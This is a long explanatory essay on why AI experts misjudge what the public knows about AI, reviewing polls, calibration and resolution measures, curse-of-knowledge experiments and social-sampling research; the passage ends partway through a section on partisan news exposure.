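# How AI experts misjudge what the public knows about AI, and what follows for public communication

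## What does it mean to misjudge what the public knows?

Specialists often misjudge how much other people know about their subject. People who work on artificial intelligence (AI) probably do so too, though few studies have tested them directly. For example, people who build or study chatbots rarely stop to explain that a "hallucination" is a made-up statement that a chatbot gives as fact. The education scholar Punya Mishra (2026), in *How do people think AI works?*, writes that people who work around AI live in something of a bubble. They talk about hallucination rates and "vibe coding" (describing a program in plain language and letting an AI model write it) "as if these concepts are common knowledge". When the Searchlight Institute and Tavern Research polled 2,301 American adults in August 2025, about half (51%) picked the right meaning of "hallucination". Another 21% thought the AI was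 creating images in its mind, and 18% thought that too many questions had overwhelmed it.

The usual explanation is that experts spend their time among people who share their knowledge, and so misjudge people who don't. An AI engineer's colleagues all know what a hallucination is, as do most of the people the engineer meets at conferences or reads online, so the engineer can easily forget how unusual these people are. Psychologists use the term "curse of knowledge" for the broader tendency to overestimate how many others know what we know. But isolation can also make experts underestimate the public. An expert who seldom talks to outsiders may not realise how much those outsiders have worked out from using AI tools, or how much they already worry.

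Mishra's post may contain an example of that second error. He concludes from the 51% that half the public doesn't know AI can make things up, but the poll question was about a word. In October 2025, Eom, Mackey and colleagues (2026) asked 2,519 American adults about both the word and the idea for *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence*. Only 39.7% said they knew what people mean when they say AI is hallucinating, yet 67.6% rejected the statement that an AI connected to the internet will never make things up. A tendency to agree with survey statements is unlikely to explain the second figure, because agreeing was the wrong answer. Even if everyone who claimed to know the word also rejected the statement, more than a quarter of the sample knew the fact but didn't claim to know the term.

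### Five kinds of knowledge

"Knowing about AI" can mean at least five things, and people can have one without the others.

The most basic kind of knowledge is awareness, which means having heard of something. It varies widely with the kind of AI. A British survey by the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute found that 61% of adults had heard of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Only 18% knew that AI might help decide who is eligible for welfare benefits, according to *What Do You Think About AI?* in Communications of the ACM. Most people will say they have "heard of AI," so an expert learns little by asking that.

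Using AI is different from knowing about it. Many people have heard of ChatGPT in the news but have never used it. Others use AI every day without thinking of it as AI, such as when their phone sorts photos by face.

Another kind of knowledge is a rough understanding of how a system works. Using a system doesn't seem to teach people much about this. In the poll that Mishra reanalysed, 28% of all respondents knew that a chatbot produces an answer by guessing which words should come next, compared with 27% of regular users.

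Knowing what current systems do well and badly is another kind of knowledge. It includes knowing whether a chatbot can write a working program, or whether it might invent a court case. People can learn this without knowing how the systems work, much as a driver can know how a car handles on ice without being able to describe the gearbox. This knowledge also goes out of date faster than the other kinds, because the systems keep changing.

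Finally, experts can misjudge whether the public understands their vocabulary. Listeners will at least notice when they don't know an obviously technical term. Words like "hallucination", "training" and "alignment" are more awkward because they already have everyday meanings. The respondents who pictured an AI seeing things in its mind already had a meaning for "hallucination", so they would have had no reason to ask for a better explanation.

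An expert can be right about one of these and wrong about another. An engineer who thinks that nearly everyone has heard of ChatGPT may be right, but may then assume that most people also know it predicts words. Mishra made a similar mistake by judging what people knew about AI's capabilities from what they knew of its vocabulary. For the same reason, the claim that "the public doesn't understand AI" can't be checked until someone specifies which kind of understanding is meant.

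### Calibration and resolution

Most surveys of AI experts ask for their beliefs about AI, such as whether it will do more good than harm or what worries them most. Experts with sound beliefs about AI may still be poor at estimating what share of a group knows a given fact about it. A researcher can know exactly how a language model picks its next word and have no idea whether 10% or 60% of adults know that it does so.

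Psychologists score judgements about other people's knowledge, such as a teacher's prediction of a student's marks, on calibration and resolution (Wei, Soderstrom and Meade, 2025, *Making judgments of learning (JOLs) for oneself versus others*). Calibration is how close the estimates are to the true level overall. A teacher who expects 90 out of 100 from a student who scores 80 is ten points too high. Resolution is how well the judge can tell high cases from low ones, even if the estimates are all too high or too low. For the public's knowledge of AI, calibration is how close an expert's average estimate comes to the true average, and resolution is how well the estimates separate widely known items from little-known ones.

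The example below uses three questions from the Searchlight poll. The public's scores are real, but Anna, Ben and Clara, the experts in the example, are invented, as are their guesses.

| Item | Public who answered correctly | Anna's guess | Ben's guess | Clara's guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What chatbots do | 86% | 96% | 55% | 56% |
| What "hallucination" means | 51% | 74% | 50% | 55% |
| How a chatbot produces an answer | 28% | 40% | 60% | 54% |
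| Average | 55% | 70% | 55% | 55% |

Anna's average estimate is 15 points too high, so her calibration is poor, but she ranks the items correctly and separates them well. Ben's average estimate is exactly right, so he would pass any test that looked only at averages, even though he thinks the least-known item is the best-known one.

The standard measure of resolution, the Goodman–Kruskal gamma, puts a number on this. It takes every pair of items and asks whether the judge ranked the two correctly. With C pairs in the right order and D in the wrong order,

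gamma = (C − D) / (C + D).

Three items make three pairs. Anna orders all three pairs correctly, so her gamma is +1. Ben correctly puts what chatbots do above what "hallucination" means but gets the other two pairs wrong, so his gamma is (1 − 2) / 3, or about −0.33.

If Anna learns that she guesses 15 points too high, she can subtract 15 from every guess and land within eight points of the truth on each item. No such correction helps Ben. He will explain what a chatbot is for and skip how it produces an answer, which is what his readers needed explained.

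Clara's example shows that both measures can miss large errors. Her average is perfect, and so is her gamma, because gamma measures only the order of her estimates, not the size of the gaps between them. Yet she is 30 points too low on one item and 26 too high on another, because she guessed "about half" every time. A study of experts' estimates therefore needs to report the errors for each item as well.

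Researchers on medical expertise disagree about whether calibration or resolution matters more when doctors judge their own knowledge. Some think the main problem is overconfidence, a failure of calibration. Others reply that doctors seldom need to rate their overall ability but often need to spot the particular case that calls for more care, which takes resolution. Fraundorf, Caddick and colleagues (2023) review the dispute in *Cognitive perspectives on maintaining physicians’ medical expertise* and think that both are probably useful. That seems true for experts addressing the public too. They need to judge how much their audience knows overall to decide how long an introduction should be, and which words are less familiar than others to decide which to define.

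Fraundorf and colleagues also point out that nobody can test someone's calibration if they state their confidence in vague words. If a doctor is "somewhat confident", no success rate would prove the doctor over- or underconfident. The same problem arises when an AI researcher agrees that "most people do not understand" AI, because "most" could mean 51% or 95%, and "understand" could refer to any of the five kinds of understanding.

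### Too high and too low

The familiar error is to overestimate how much people know. A 2021 xkcd comic, transcribed on explain xkcd's *Average Familiarity* page, jokes about it. One geochemist tells another that the average person probably knows the chemical formulas only for olivine and one or two feldspars, and the other adds quartz. Both realize that most people know less than they do, but they greatly underestimate the gap. The comic illustrates the error but is not evidence that experts make it.

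The opposite error is to underestimate what lay people can grasp, or what already concerns them. One form is the deficit model, the view that the public resists a technology mainly because it lacks information. A University College London team surveyed 4,260 AI researchers in the summer of 2024. Its report, *Visions, values, voices* (UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation, 2025), concludes that researchers tend to see the public this way. Roshni Modhvadia, who co-wrote the British survey of public attitudes, disagrees with them, and told *Communications of the ACM* that people understand what AI might mean for society and hold nuanced views that don't depend on knowing the technical detail.

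The deficit model is a claim about causes, so it can be wrong even when a researcher is right about how much the public knows. Suppose a researcher correctly estimates that 28% of adults know how a chatbot produces its answers. It doesn't follow that the other 72% would trust chatbots more if they knew. Many of their worries are about matters such as fraud or the use of personal data, which people can judge quite well without knowing anything about word prediction.

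The London survey offers some support for Modhvadia. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) compared the researchers' answers with an earlier official survey of the British public. Both groups chose the same three harms most often from a list: disinformation, the use of data without consent, and cybercrime. The survey team had expected the two groups to differ markedly. The result is evidence against the idea that public worry is mere confusion, but it does not show how well people understand the harms they picked, because picking "cybercrime" from a list takes less understanding than bringing it up unprompted.

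One expert can easily make both errors in the same talk. They might use the word "hallucination" without defining it, then assume the audience couldn't follow an explanation of why chatbots make things up and leave it out.

### When experts and the public simply disagree

Experts and the public may answer a question differently because they hold different opinions, not because either group has misjudged anything. The Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, surveyed 5,410 adults and 1,013 AI experts, whom it defined as people whose work or research relates to AI and found among authors and presenters at AI conferences. Among the public, 51% were more concerned than excited about AI's growing use in daily life, compared with 15% of the experts. These figures compare how each group feels about AI, so they don't show that experts are out of touch with the public. An expert could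 be excited about AI, know that half the country is more concerned than excited, and think that half is mistaken.

Experts can also misjudge the public's views when the two groups agree. In the same Pew survey, 58% of the public and 56% of the experts worried that the US government would not go far enough in regulating AI. If the experts had believed that only 20% of the public shared this worry, they would have been badly wrong, and comparing the two groups' opinions would not have revealed the error.

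Statements about how much people *ought* to worry cause a similar problem. O'Donovan and colleagues found that researchers in companies were more likely than others to agree that the public worries too much about AI's risks. A researcher's answer depends on both how much they think the public worries and how much worry they think the risks deserve, and the question doesn't separate the two. Even a researcher who knew exactly how much the public worries could answer either way.

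### What would count as evidence

Showing that an expert has misjudged what the public knows requires comparing the expert's estimate with a measurement of the public's knowledge of the same item at the same time. The expert has to give a number for a named population, on a question that members of that population have answered.

*Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), a survey of expert forecasts, contains half of such a test. It asked specialists what share of citizens will believe that digital minds (computer systems with experiences of their own) exist, ten years after somebody creates the first one. Those estimates can't be checked yet. The survey also asked the specialists to guess their own colleagues' median answer, which could be checked immediately. The experts in AI research and policy guessed 53.9%, and the true median was 57.5%. All four groups of specialists guessed low, by between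 3.6 and 8.4 points, though none of the gaps was statistically significant. To test whether experts misjudge the public, a survey would need to ask them what the public believes now and compare their guesses with the public's own answers.

Surveying groups at different times or from different populations can produce a gap on its own. The London team compared its 2024 survey of researchers from 92 countries with British surveys from 2023, and it warns against reading the comparison too precisely. These differences may be tolerable when comparing opinions about harms, but a year could account for the entire gap in awareness of a new product.

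The public figure also needs scrutiny before anyone uses it to judge an expert's estimate. Two polls, taken two months apart, measured whether Americans knew what "hallucination" means. In one, respondents chose from several definitions, and 51% chose correctly, some presumably by luck. In the other, respondents reported whether they knew the meaning, and 39.7% said they did. An expert who had guessed 45% would be too low by the first poll and too high by the second. So an error of five or ten points may come from the wording of the question.

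A fair test also needs a comparison group of non-experts, because almost everyone misjudges percentages in a predictable way. In *Some notes on probability judgement*, the mathematical psychologist Danielle Navarro (2025) explains that people greatly overestimate small shares of the American population, such as the share who are transgender, and greatly underestimate large ones, such as the share who own a car. Suppose that 10% of adults know some piece of AI jargon, and AI engineers guess 30%. If plumbers and accountants also guess 30%, the engineers' error isn't evidence of the curse of knowledge. Their expertise could be a factor only if they guessed higher than the others, for instance 45%. The same tendency makes people guess too low about anything that most of the public knows or worries about, so it can be mistaken for either kind of error.

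## Why does knowing something make it seem widely known?

To test whether knowing something makes people overestimate what others know, researchers can tell a fact to some participants, chosen at random, and ask all of them what an outsider would think. The two groups should otherwise be similar, so any difference in their guesses comes from knowing the fact. Psychologists have run experiments like this since the 1970s and have mostly found that people who know the fact overestimate what outsiders know, though often by less than the phrase "curse of knowledge" suggests.

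### Knowing how the story ends

In *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, a reprint of a 1975 paper, Fischhoff (2003) gave Israeli students a 150-word account of a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, along with four possible endings. Some students weren't told how the war ended. The others were each told that one of the four endings had happened, whether or not it had. All the students then estimated how likely each ending had been, given the facts in the account. Among English-speaking students, those who weren't told an ending gave a British victory a 34% chance, and those told that the British had won gave it 57%. Across this story and three others, being told an ending raised its estimated probability in all 24 comparisons, by 10.8 percentage points on average.

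That increase needn't be a mistake, because the way a war ended can teach us something about the two armies. So Fischhoff told new students an ending and asked them to answer as if they hadn't known it. They still rated it 9.2 points higher than students who hadn't known. Then he asked students to guess what others who hadn't learned the ending had answered. Students who knew the ending guessed 8.7 points higher than students who didn't, even though the instructions reminded them that the others hadn't learned it. The students who knew the ending were in much the same position as an expert who has to imagine not knowing something.

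People can't rely on remembering their own ignorance either. Before Richard Nixon visited China and the Soviet Union in 1972, Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked people how likely various events were, such as Nixon meeting Chairman Mao. Weeks or months later, if they thought an event had happened, they remembered giving it a higher probability than they had. An engineer who tries to recall what first confused them about language models may misremember in the same way.

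FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists one successful replication of Fischhoff's experiments and two failures. The successful one had 890 participants and found a moderate effect of 0.60 standard deviations (Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by how much people typically vary). But it repeated the experiment in which people answer for their own former selves, so it doesn't directly confirm the result about guessing what others thought.

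### Betting on what other people believe

Fischhoff's students lost nothing by being wrong. An economist might expect people to set aside their private knowledge when money depends on it, or expect a market to correct those who don't. Camerer, Loewenstein and Weber (1989) tested both ideas in *The Curse of Knowledge in Economic Settings* and gave the error its name, which Robin Hogarth had suggested.

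Fifty-one business students first read reports on eight real companies, with earnings up to 1979, and predicted what each would earn in 1980. Two months later, two groups of nine students read the same reports with the true 1980 earnings filled in. They then traded an asset that paid the average of the first students' predictions. The true earnings were no use to the traders, because the payout depended only on people who hadn't seen them.

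Even so, the traders set prices that were biased towards the true earnings. Camerer and colleagues described the error with a simple formula:

informed guess = w × true figure + (1 − w) × uninformed prediction.

The value of w ranges from 0, if the traders ignore what they know, as they should, to 1, if they assume that everyone knows it. Prices settled between these extremes. Other students, who hadn't seen the true earnings, guessed the forecasters' average without any consistent bias, so the extra information must have caused the error.

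To measure the effect of trading, the researchers had another 32 business students make the same guesses on their own and paid them a dollar for each close guess, but the bias persisted. Some of these students also learned the right answer after every guess, and they did no better than the rest. Trading cut the bias by about half, although the reduction was statistically significant for only three of the eight companies. The less biased traders seemed to know they were less biased. They made slightly more than their share of the bids and trades, which moved prices in the right direction, but speakers who overestimate what an audience knows get no comparable correction.

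One of the company reports suggests how knowing an answer can affect a guess about other people. Diamond Shamrock, a chemicals company, earned $3.37 a share in 1979 and $3.66 in 1980. The report mentioned that an acquisition had reduced the 1979 figure by about 30 cents and would matter less the next year. That remark stands out mainly to someone who already knows that earnings rose by about that much. A trader who knew the 1980 figure could easily overlook this and suppose that any careful reader would add the 30 cents back.

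Camerer and colleagues offered this only as an illustration, but Fischhoff had measured something similar. He asked students how important each sentence in the war story was. One sentence said that British officers had learned caution after early defeats. Students who had read that the British won rated it much more important than did students who had read that the Gurkhas won. The students also expected others who knew no ending to find the same sentences important. Similarly, someone who knows that a chatbot predicts words may see its confident mistakes as obvious signs of this and assume that ordinary users have noticed too.

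### Starting from oneself and correcting

Psychologists often explain these results by anchoring and adjustment, in which people start from one value, here their own knowledge, and usually adjust it too little. In a 1999 model by the psychologist Raymond Nickerson, people adjust in two steps. An engineer preparing a talk for nurses would start from what they know and allow for anything unusual about their background, such as a computer science degree. This gives a rough estimate of what people in general know. The engineer would then adjust that estimate using anything they know about the audience, perhaps that the nurses use a chatbot for paperwork.

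Either correction can fall short. The engineer may not realise that a word like "training" has a special meaning at work, and so may not correct for it. Or they may know so little about nurses that they have to rely on their picture of people in general.

The Searchlight poll from the last section found that 28% of American adults knew how a chatbot produces an answer. If the engineer tried to estimate that figure, they would start at 100%, because they know how themselves, and would have to come down 72 points to be right. If they made only 70% of that correction, they would come down about 50 points and estimate that about 50% of adults know.

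In general, if K is the true percentage and a is the share of the correction that the expert makes,

estimate = K + (1 − a) × (100 − K).

This is the formula from the trading experiment, with w equal to 1 − a, here 0.3. It implies that the error is biggest for the least-known facts. The same engineer would estimate that 90% of the public knew what chatbots do, when 86% did, and that 66% knew the meaning of "hallucination", when 51% did. Those estimates are 4 and 15 points too high, compared with 22 for how a chatbot produces an answer. All three are still in the right order, so an expert who always fell short by the same proportion would have poor calibration but perfect resolution.

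This simple version also can't explain why experts ever underestimate the public. Someone who starts at 100% and doesn't come down far enough will always guess too high. To guess too low, they would have to correct too much, or start from not knowing something themselves, such as what ordinary users have learned from using a product every day.

### What happens as people learn

Most of this research compares people who know a fact with people who don't. In *The "curse of knowledge" when predicting others' knowledge*, Tullis and Feder (2022) instead followed the same people as they learned. They chose 40 trivia questions on subjects such as geography, sport and history, and used the scores of 100 students to measure how well known each answer was. The share of students who knew the answer ranged from 2% to 89% across the questions, with an average of 44%. Other students then estimated these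 percentages.

In the first of four experiments, 131 students answered each question, saw the correct answer, and estimated how many others would know it without having studied it. They went through the list three times.

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions the students answered correctly | 43% | 81% | 88% |
| Their average estimate for others | 53% | 55% | 57% |
| Average overestimate | 9 points | 11 points | 12 points |
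| Resolution | 0.55 | 0.51 | 0.49 |

Tullis and Feder measured resolution by the correlation between the estimates and the true percentages. The correlation is 1 when the two rise exactly in step and 0 when they are unrelated. Both calibration and resolution got slightly worse as the students learned. The students' own scores doubled, while their estimates for others rose by only four points. If we treat them as knowing every answer by the end, they had made nearly four-fifths of the correction they needed, slightly more than the engineer in the example.

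These students had seen each answer before making their first estimate, so the table can't show how seeing the answers affected their estimates. In the second experiment, students saw the answers to only half the questions. Based on a line fitted to the results, their estimates for the other half were within a point of the truth, on average, in every round. For questions whose answers they saw, the estimates were about 6 points too high in the first round and nearly 10 points too high by the third.

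Seeing an answer made students overestimate how many others knew it, but also made them better at telling hard questions from easy ones. Resolution was about 0.1 higher for questions shown with answers, probably because an answer gives some clue to how obscure it is. Someone who doesn't know the capital of a country can still tell, on seeing its name, whether they have heard of it. Resolution fell as students went through the questions repeatedly, whether or not they saw the answers.

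In the third experiment, students no longer had to answer a question before estimating how many others could. They just saw it with or without its answer. Their estimates were still around 6 points higher when the answer was shown. But this time neither calibration nor resolution got significantly worse over the three rounds, even though in a final test the students knew 76% of the answers they had seen, compared with 33% of the others. Their growing knowledge had much less effect on their estimates when nothing made them think about whether they could answer.

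Since that conclusion relied on comparing separate experiments, Tullis and Feder tested it directly in their fourth experiment, with 352 students. The students studied ten of the facts once, ten twice, ten three times and ten not at all. Some then answered each question just before estimating how many others would know it, while the rest made all their estimates before answering any questions. The estimates of those who answered first tracked their own knowledge more closely, being lower than the other group's for unstudied facts and higher for facts studied two or three times. But both groups overestimated far more for facts they had studied three times than for unstudied ones, and resolution was almost identical, at 0.48 for those who answered first and 0.47 for the others.

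Tullis and Feder conclude that the main problem is that people lack anything better to go on than their own knowledge, not that they rely on it too heavily. At first, whether a student can answer a question is a fair sign of how hard it is, but it stops being one once the student knows nearly every answer. The students in the first experiment seemed to recognise this. On the fitted lines, the weight they gave to their own performance fell from about 0.57 to 0.30, while the weight it deserved fell from about 0.48 to 0.29. By the end they were relying on their own performance about as much as they should have, but they had found nothing to use instead. An AI engineer who knows every answer in a quiz about chatbots would have the same trouble picking out the hard questions.

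The fourth experiment gives this conclusion less support than Tullis and Feder suggest. Students who had to answer first gave their own performance a weight of 0.55, and those who estimated first gave it 0.48, but the warranted weight was only about 0.35. Removing the need to answer first therefore closed little more than a third of the gap, and a bigger reduction in students' reliance on their own performance might have improved their resolution. Tullis and Feder also accept that their results can't show why calibration gets worse. Too little adjustment may well explain why estimates are too high overall, while the lack of other clues explains why people struggle to tell which facts are obscure.

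Another possible cause is fluency, the ease with which something comes to mind. Someone who can answer a question instantly may take their speed as a sign that the question is easy. In the first experiment, the average time to answer fell from 10.6 to 4.2 seconds. But as the students got faster, they gave less weight to cues such as speed, so fluency probably doesn't explain why their resolution fell. It could still have raised all their estimates.

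### When your own knowledge is a good guide

Judging others by yourself is often sensible. Suppose Dana has no idea what percentage of adults know a certain fact, so she treats every percentage from 0 to 100 as equally likely. Her best guess is 50%. If Dana is a typical adult and finds that she knows the fact, she should raise her guess to 67%, because a typical adult is more likely to know something that many people know. If she doesn't know it, she should lower her guess to 33%.

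Now suppose that Dana is an AI engineer who learned the fact at work. She would have known it however obscure it was, so her knowing it is no evidence about anyone else, and her best guess is still 50%. Treating her own knowledge as evidence worked when she was a typical adult, but now it makes her overestimate how many people know the fact. She may not notice that she is no longer typical.

A single estimate can be hard to interpret. If an engineer guesses that 50% of adults know how a chatbot produces an answer, they may have started from their own knowledge and corrected too little, or they may have no idea and have picked the middle of the scale. Asking about a well-known fact as well would help to distinguish the two. An engineer who corrects too little will say that about 90% of people know what chatbots do, which is nearly right, but one who has no idea will still say 50%, which is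 far too low.

### The missing violin

Some psychologists have argued that our own knowledge interferes with predicting what another person will do, even when we know exactly what that person believes. Susan Birch and Paul Bloom tested this in *The curse of knowledge in reasoning about false beliefs* (2007) with a picture story like those used with young children. Vicki puts her violin in a blue container and leaves the room. Her sister Denise moves the violin to another container, then rearranges all the containers so that a red one stands where the blue one was. Birch and Bloom asked participants where Vicki would look first.

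What Denise does with the violin doesn't change what Vicki believes. Yet participants who knew it was in the red container gave Vicki a 34% chance of looking there, compared with 23% among participants who knew only that it had moved (d = 0.469). Birch and Bloom found no such effect when Denise put the violin in a purple container that stood somewhere else. They concluded that private knowledge misleads adults only when it points to a place where the other person might plausibly look.

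The original experiment had only about 50 participants per condition, so it measured the effect imprecisely. Ryskin and Brown-Schmidt (2014), in *Do Adults Show a Curse of Knowledge in False-Belief Reasoning?*, ran seven versions with 3,074 people and found a combined effect of d = 0.20, less than half the original. In their largest version, participants who knew where the violin was gave estimates about 5.5 percentage points higher than those who didn't (22.1% versus 16.5%). They doubt that an effect this small matters much in everyday life. A student's replication of the original experiment, listed in FORRT's *The Curse of Knowledge in Reasoning About False Beliefs*, did not reproduce its result.

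Farrar and Ostojić (2018), in *Does social distance modulate adults’ egocentric biases when reasoning about false beliefs?*, suspected that people project their knowledge mainly onto others like themselves, and that Ryskin and Brown-Schmidt found a weaker effect because many of their participants hadn't identified with Vicki. In Farrar and Ostojić's first experiment, which used a hidden ball, the effect for characters who resembled the participants was almost exactly as large as Birch and Bloom's. But across all three of their experiments, with 1,308 people in total, the effect was no smaller for characters from another ethnic group, or even for a dog. A lack of identification with Vicki is therefore unlikely to explain the weaker results.

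It isn't clear that these tasks measure the influence of private knowledge, either. Samuel (2023) found in *A curse of knowledge or a curse of uncertainty?* that people who didn't know where a ball had gone gave more probability to boxes that the story never mentioned. The gap between informed and uninformed participants could therefore come partly from how people assign probabilities when they are unsure. In *Rethinking Egocentric Bias* (O'Connor, Lucas and Riggs, 2023), participants used a computer mouse to show where someone wrongly believed a set of keys to be. If participants' own knowledge had influenced their responses, the mouse should have strayed towards the keys' real location. In three preregistered experiments, the researchers found no sign that it did.

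These results count against the idea that adults always have to suppress their own knowledge before they can understand what someone else thinks. They matter less for an expert's estimate of what the public knows, because the violin story makes Vicki's beliefs clear, whereas an expert usually has to guess what an audience believes. People prone to one kind of error also don't seem more prone to the other. *Hindsight Bias and False-Belief Reasoning From Preschool to Old Age* (2021) found both hindsight bias and false-belief errors at every stage of life, but no correlation between them.

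### How large is the effect?

When people estimate what others know or would have thought, knowing the answer raises their estimates by roughly 5 to 10 percentage points. Fischhoff's students gave estimates for others that were 8.7 points higher when they knew the ending, and Tullis and Feder's gave estimates about 6 to 9 points higher when they had seen the answer. Earlier studies of such estimates found values of d from 0.38 to more than 1. These aren't directly comparable with the 0.20 from the violin task, because some experiments compare the same people under different conditions and others compare separate groups, which can give very different values of d for the same change. When people predict what one person with a known false belief will do, the effect is usually smaller, and in some tasks researchers can't detect it.

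A shift of 5 to 10 points is no bigger than the error that a poll question's wording can cause, so researchers surveying AI experts could easily miss it or mistake something else for it. The effect may be larger outside the laboratory, though. Tullis and Feder cite several studies in which teachers overestimated what their students knew, across many ages and subjects. That fits the curse of knowledge, but a teacher who has just taught something also has other reasons to expect students to know it.

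Unlike experts, the students in the trivia experiments had learned the answers minutes earlier and could remember doing so, which made it easy to see which of their knowledge was unusual. Tullis and Feder suspect that the students would have overestimated others' knowledge more if they'd had time to forget where they learned the answers. Someone who has worked on language models for ten years may no longer remember learning that these models predict words, and the easiest people to compare themselves with are colleagues, who know it too.

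## How do colleagues, feeds and work tools distort the picture?

Even an expert who could set aside their own knowledge might misjudge the public, because the people around them are a poor sample of it. Suppose an AI engineer wants to guess what share of American adults have ever used a chatbot. They think of the people they talk to regularly, count those who have used one, and assume the country is similar. Psychologists call this social sampling, which means judging a population from the people we happen to meet or read.

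In 2024, 98% of the AI experts in the Pew survey described earlier had used a chatbot, compared with 33% of American adults (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025, *Artificial intelligence in daily life*). Suppose the engineer has 40 colleagues and 10 other contacts, and both groups match those percentages. On average, 39.2 of the colleagues and 3.3 of the other contacts would have used a chatbot, or 42.5 of the 50 people. The engineer would therefore guess that 85% of adults had used one, which is 52 points too high even though the count is accurate.

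It helps surprisingly little to realise that colleagues are unusual. If the engineer counts each colleague as only half a person, the estimate becomes

(0.5 × 39.2 + 3.3) / (0.5 × 40 + 10) = 22.9 / 30, or about 76%.

If the engineer counts each colleague as a tenth of a person, their estimate is still 52%. To reach 33%, they would have to ignore their colleagues entirely. That would leave a sample of ten people, which could easily give anything from 20% to 50% by chance.

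The same contacts would lead the engineer to underestimate how common something is when it is rarer among colleagues than among the public. For example, Pew found that 15% of experts and 51% of the public are more concerned than excited about AI. At those rates, about 11 of the 50 contacts would feel that way, so the engineer would guess 22% nationally. One skewed sample can therefore make an expert overestimate how many people use AI and underestimate how many worry about it.

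### Assuming that others would do the same

The false consensus effect is the tendency to think our own opinions and habits are more common than they are. Ross, Greene and House (1977), in *The “False Consensus Effect”*, asked 80 Stanford students to walk around campus for half an hour wearing a large advertising board that read either "Eat at Joe's" or "Repent", and 60% agreed. Those who agreed thought 62% of other students would too, while those who refused thought only 33% would.

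The two groups were estimating the same number, so at least one was wrong. But people who show the effect don't always overestimate how common their own choice is. Of the students asked to wear the "Eat at Joe's" board, 70% agreed, yet those who agreed guessed that only 61% would. Those who refused guessed 43%, and Ross and colleagues defined the effect by the difference between the two groups' guesses.

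One cause they suggested was that we mostly know people who share our background and interests. That can't be the whole explanation, because few students would have known anyone who had been asked to wear an advertising board. They also suggested that people fill in the details of a situation differently. A student who expected ridicule would refuse and expect others to refuse for the same reason.

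We can sensibly treat our own choice as evidence about other people, as Dana's example showed in the last section. Engelmann and Strobel (2004), in *The False Consensus Effect*, therefore call the effect false only when people give their own choice more weight than they would give a randomly chosen person's. They tested this with 128 students in Bonn, who sat in groups of four and started with €10 each. Each student decided whether to hold a lottery that took €2 from every member of the group and gave €10 to one of them. Each student then guessed how many of the 12 students in the other groups had chosen a lottery, and earned €15 for an exact answer.

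Some students learned how many people in their own group had chosen a lottery. In all but one of these groups, students gave their own choice too little weight, the opposite of a false consensus effect. Others saw only how much money they had ended up with, though they could have worked out the number of lottery choices from that. For example, a student who had chosen a lottery and ended up with €16 could deduce that exactly one other member had chosen one. In these groups, the estimates always leaned towards the students' own choices.

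Engelmann and Strobel conclude that people neglect information that takes some effort to get, rather than being inherently self-centred. AI experts may be in a similar position. They have to look up how many people use chatbots, but they see their colleagues using them every day.

### How well people know their own circles

The engineer in the example knew exactly which contacts had used a chatbot. *Social sampling explains apparent biases in judgments of social environments* (Galesic, Olsson and Rieskamp, 2012) examines how well real people know their contacts, using a survey of 1,646 people representative of the Dutch population. Participants described their own income, education, friendships and other characteristics, and estimated how these varied across the country. Three months later, 1,416 of them made the same estimates for the adults they had met in person at least twice that year.

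If people describe their own circles accurately, the average of their descriptions should closely resemble the country as a whole, and it did. For a typical characteristic, the average description of a circle was within about 5 percentage points of the true national figure for each category, while the average estimate for the country was about 9 points off. Galesic and colleagues argue that people can reason without bias and still misjudge a country, because they know their own surroundings well and extrapolate from them.

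People seem to allow for the fact that their friends resemble them. Galesic, Olsson and Rieskamp (2018), in *A Sampling Model of Social Judgment*, found that participants usually thought their own category was less common in the country than in their own circle. In their model, people first leave out the contacts most like themselves, then try to recall which of the others have the characteristic in question, and miss a few.

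With Galesic and colleagues' illustrative values, the engineer would leave out the most similar 10% of contacts, all of them chatbot users, leaving 37.5 users among 45 people, or 83%. If the engineer then forgets one in ten of those users, the estimate falls to 75%. Some of the average corrections were larger when the researchers fitted the model to answers from American and German participants, but even the largest would only lower the engineer's estimate to about 62%, nearly twice the true figure.

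The model also predicts that people will underestimate the size of whichever group a question names, because they fail to recall some of its members. In a test with 104 Americans, the false consensus effect was largest when people estimated the share of others unlike them, and smallest when they estimated the share like them. A survey that asks AI experts how many people *don't* know a fact may therefore make them look more out of touch than one that asks how many people do.

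How closed a person's circle is also affects their estimates of what other people are like. *Homophily and minority size explain perception biases in social networks* (Lee, Karimi and colleagues, 2017) used a computer model of a network in which people prefer to connect with others like themselves, a tendency called homophily. The simulated people had no psychological biases and estimated how common a characteristic was from the share of their contacts who had it. When homophily was strong, members of a minority overestimated its size and everyone else underestimated it.

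Lee and colleagues measured the error by dividing the estimate by the true share. In a completely closed group, everyone has the characteristic, so members estimate 100%. They would overestimate the share of the public that knows an AI term by a factor of two if the true share is 50%, and by a factor of 50 if it is 2%.

The researchers found broadly the same pattern when they surveyed about 100 people each in the United States, Germany and South Korea. But participants often overestimated very small groups even when the model predicted that they would guess too low, probably because nobody can guess below zero, so random errors about rare things mostly push estimates up. This is another reason to compare experts with non-experts before blaming the experts' social circles.

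All of these surveys relied on people's descriptions of their contacts. Errors in those descriptions could have cancelled out in the Dutch averages, so Giese and Hoffmann (2023), in *Socializing social sampling models*, checked the descriptions directly. They asked 108 of the 112 first-year psychology students at the University of Konstanz about their habits and recorded who knew whom. The students reported about 5 alcoholic drinks a week on average, but guessed nearly 8 for the whole year group. They also overestimated their own acquaintances' drinking, guessing 7.5 drinks when those acquaintances reported 5.6.

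So people can misjudge even those they know, and Giese and Hoffmann conclude that sampling from a social circle doesn't fully explain such errors. But the students' acquaintances drank about as much as the rest of the year group, so relying on them as a sample would have caused little error. An AI engineer's colleagues differ from the public far more than those acquaintances differed from their year group. The study also suggests that the engineer may be wrong about what those colleagues know.

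### News that one side has heard

Two groups that follow different news may each assume that everyone has seen the same stories. Beattie and Beattie (2023), in *Political polarization*, tested this in Hong Kong during the 2019 protests and in the United States in early 2022. They recruited 449 people in Hong Kong by handing out flyers at rallies, though only 49 supported the government. For the American sample, they recruited 103 Democrats and 98 Republicans online.

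The researchers chose recent stories from news outlets that each side favoured. In the United States, these were Rachel Maddow's television programme, popular with Democrats, and Tucker Carlson's, popular with Republicans. Participants read a one-sentence summary of each story and said whether they had heard of it. If they had, they also said whether they thought most other people hadn't, few people on the other side had, or almost everyone had.

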